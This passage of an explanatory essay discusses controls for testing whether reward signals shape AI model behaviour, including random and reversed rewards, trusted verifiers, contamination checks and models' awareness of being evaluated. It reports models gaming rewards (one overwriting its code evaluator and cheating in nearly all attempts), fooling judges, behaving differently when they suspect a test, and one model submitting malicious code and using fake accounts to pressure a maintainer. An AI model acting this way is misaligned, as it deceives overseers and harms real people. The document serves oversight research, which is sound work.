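That share is only a rough guide. It depends on when training stops. Halfway through training, the gap between the two copies was 13.2 points, or 46% of the gain at that stage. With 500 questions, chance could also shift the difference by about five points either way, before counting the variation between runs. The share also depends on the starting score. The untrained model had reached 68.8% with a different prompt, and measured from that score, the same 7.7 points would be nearly 80% of the gain.

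The two copies may also have improved in different ways, since the use of code eventually fell with correct rewards but kept rising with coin flips. If so, subtraction doesn't work, because it requires correct rewards to have had all the effects of the coin flips plus some of their own.

The share also varies widely between models. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 snapshot from the end of pretraining, which gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 without them. By the same subtraction, correct rewards account for about 95% of the 79.5-point gain.

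Random rewards can also make a model worse, so the comparison should include the untrained model. If random rewards lowered a score by 10 points and correct rewards raised it by 10, the 20-point difference between the two trained models would overstate how much training with correct rewards had improved the score.

Gupta and Joshi recommend another baseline that rewards any answer in the right format. Halfway through the MATH-500 runs, the copy trained this way was only 6.8 points behind the one trained on correct answers. An overseer who stopped then could not have ruled out that most of the gain came from formatting.

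### Rewarding the opposite

If a copy of the model improves when coin flips decide its rewards, the model could improve without correct rewards. The overseer still needs to test whether a different signal could have led to different behavior, and can do so by rewarding the opposite behavior. The table uses made-up score changes to show how the two controls work together.

| Correct rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Likely explanation |
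|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +20 | +20 | The signal hardly affects this behavior |
| +20 | +20 | −20 | The signal can steer the behavior, but the model didn't need it to improve |
| +20 | 0 | −20 | The signal steered the behavior, and the improvement depended on it |

The results for freshly generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?* nearly matched the last row, as performance collapsed under inverted rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for answers that a judge graded against a list of criteria. Reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it much less.

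A collapse in performance under a reversed reward is only fairly weak evidence that the reward steers the model's behavior. Nonsense scores as well as a careful mistake under that reward, so the model may have lost the ability to do the task. The test is more informative when both directions of the reward lead to competent behavior, as when one copy of the model is rewarded for short answers and the other for long ones.

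The reversed signal must also be a true opposite of the original. Shao and colleagues' rule rewarded wrong answers, but it still favored answers that were readable or close to correct.

### Other models and new questions

If a training method works on one family of models and fails on the rest, the gain probably depends on that family's prior. The comparison is only useful if correct rewards improve the other models. The earliest OLMo-2 snapshot barely improved even with correct rewards, so it could not be used to distinguish a good signal from a useless one. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that Mao and colleagues also trained, was a better test because it improved substantially with correct rewards and only slightly with random ones.

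An overseer can guard against memorized answers by testing a model on questions written after its training data ended. An overseer can also check an older test for contamination by giving the model the start of each question and seeing whether it can supply the rest, but some endings are easy to guess. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B with questions from AIME 2025, which were newer than both models. Given 80% of each question, Qwen completed 16.7% of them word for word and Llama completed 10%. Given 60%, neither completed any. This check therefore needs some questions that are known to be new, to show how often a model succeeds by guessing.

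A gain on new questions shows that the model isn't just recalling answers, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the training signal. OLMo-2 sometimes improved on newly generated problems even when its rewards were random. An overseer therefore also has to test the control copies on the new questions.

### Scores that training never uses

An overseer can have a trusted verifier score some of the model's answers during training without using those scores as rewards. If the training reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model is learning to exploit the reward's mistakes.

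Gupta and Joshi describe several runs where this happened. The two scores separated at around step 450 with one AI judge, and began to separate at around step 250 with a program that checked answers to logic problems. In a run that used majority voting, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

An overseer learns less when two scores rise together, because the model's prior might be responsible for both increases. The trusted scorer can also be wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained models with AI judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and used a separate "gold" judge to measure quality. The models learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

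Rewording the answers is another way to check a score. When researchers rephrased the answers of a model trained on step-by-step grades for its reasoning, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so that part seems to have come from the wording.

The overseer should also test the model on cases unlike those in training. In one experiment with faulty rewards for mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9, which a mathematics test would have missed. No set of such tests is complete, and good behavior on them may come from the prior, so the overseer needs to run them on the control copies too.

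### When the target is values

These controls are harder to apply to values such as honesty. The MATH-500 subtraction works because a program can count each copy's right answers, but someone has to judge whether each reply is honest. If the judges miss the same things as the raters who supplied the training signal, a model can satisfy both for the wrong reason.

Good behavior may also predate the training. Suppose an assistant refuses to help forge signatures in 95% of cases before any feedback on the subject and in 96% afterward. The feedback might be able to teach a model to refuse, but this model already refused so often that there was almost nothing to correct.

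Reversed ratings would show whether feedback can change the behavior. However, the overseer would have to train a model to help forgers, and the experiments with insecure code suggest that the damage might spread to other behavior. Spoiling a good model may also be easier than correcting a bad one, so the test might not tell the overseer whether feedback can correct a bad model.

A more direct test, used in the sandbagging experiments, is to plant a fault and see whether ordinary feedback removes it. Faults that researchers plant in a short round of training may be easier to remove than ones a model picked up in pretraining, so feedback that removes the first kind may not remove the second.

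Research on preferences and character includes partial versions of the random and reversed controls. In the experiments that added errors to preference data, the signal became random when half of the preferences were wrong. Training no longer helped at that point, so its benefit had depended on information in the preferences.

Tan and colleagues ran something close to a reversed control when they compared training on unpopular tastes with training on popular ones. The signal changed the model's character in a direction that was hard to guess from the labels. *Teaching Claude Why* compared advice with and without constitutional rewriting, which also changed the content of the signal but did not randomize or reverse it.

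None of these studies applied random or reversed feedback to the safety or character training of a production model. Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly leaves out reward models learned from human preferences, so it can't be used to determine whether anyone has done this.

### When the model suspects a test

Behavioral tests have a further problem if the model can recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

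A simple example shows what could go wrong. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the overseer will see misbehavior in

0.04 × 20% = 0.8%

of them. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 20% = 18% of those.

AISI's figure doesn't show that this is happening. A model can consider the possibility that it's being tested without believing it is, and it can believe it's being tested without acting differently. But only about 4% of the cases show what the model does when it hasn't raised the possibility, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

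The direct evidence on how suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Some of the prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

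*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so these tests made them look less safe than they were.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was for did. Right and wrong explanations moved performance in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often misstated the test's purpose. This may help reconcile the results with the experiment on Fable 5.2, where the added line mentioned both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

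A model can also behave much worse while suspecting that it is being tested. In a security challenge in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

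Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, since the test may be the reason it behaves well.

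XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. An overseer can't settle this by counting good runs, because both explanations predict them.

Comparing control copies trained on different signals would help somewhat. If two copies suspect a test equally often but still behave differently, suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference. But if suspicion makes both copies behave perfectly, the overseer will see no difference between them. Training might also change how often a copy suspects a test, so the overseer would have to measure that too.

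### Audits and measurements inside the model

One way around the problem is to watch models in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which auditors try to bring out bad behavior. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

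Audits have had some success when researchers knew the right answer. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which researchers planted biases in AI judges. The models being trained began to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An AI auditing agent that was blind to the judge flagged all six runs in which this happened. The sample is very small, though, and includes only biases that researchers had planted.

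Auditors can also test the same disposition at several points in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A change that grows with training is hard to attribute to the prior alone, though auditors would need a run with different rewards to show which part of the training caused it.

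Apollo, which tests models for scheming, plans to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a second group's plan to spend six weeks checking how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Neither group has reported results yet.

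Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test. LessWrong user cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made.

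Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable to AISI's 96%, which counts cases where the model merely considered the possibility.

In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior. Awareness might lead the model to a better or worse choice than it would otherwise have made. To find out, a developer could suppress the internal activity linked to recognizing a test, run the same cases again and compare the results. This applies the logic of steering to the model's beliefs instead of its rewards.

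Internal measurements can sometimes detect a problem that the reward misses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that tracked the cheating during training. When they reduced the reward for attempts that showed the pattern strongly, cheating fell to 24.9% and the share of programming problems the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

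But once a measurement affects the reward, it stops being an independent check, because the model may learn to cheat without producing the pattern being measured. The overseer then needs another measurement that training doesn't use. The researchers had also derived their measurement from contrasting pairs of sentences chosen to bring out the idea of a shortcut, so they already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for.
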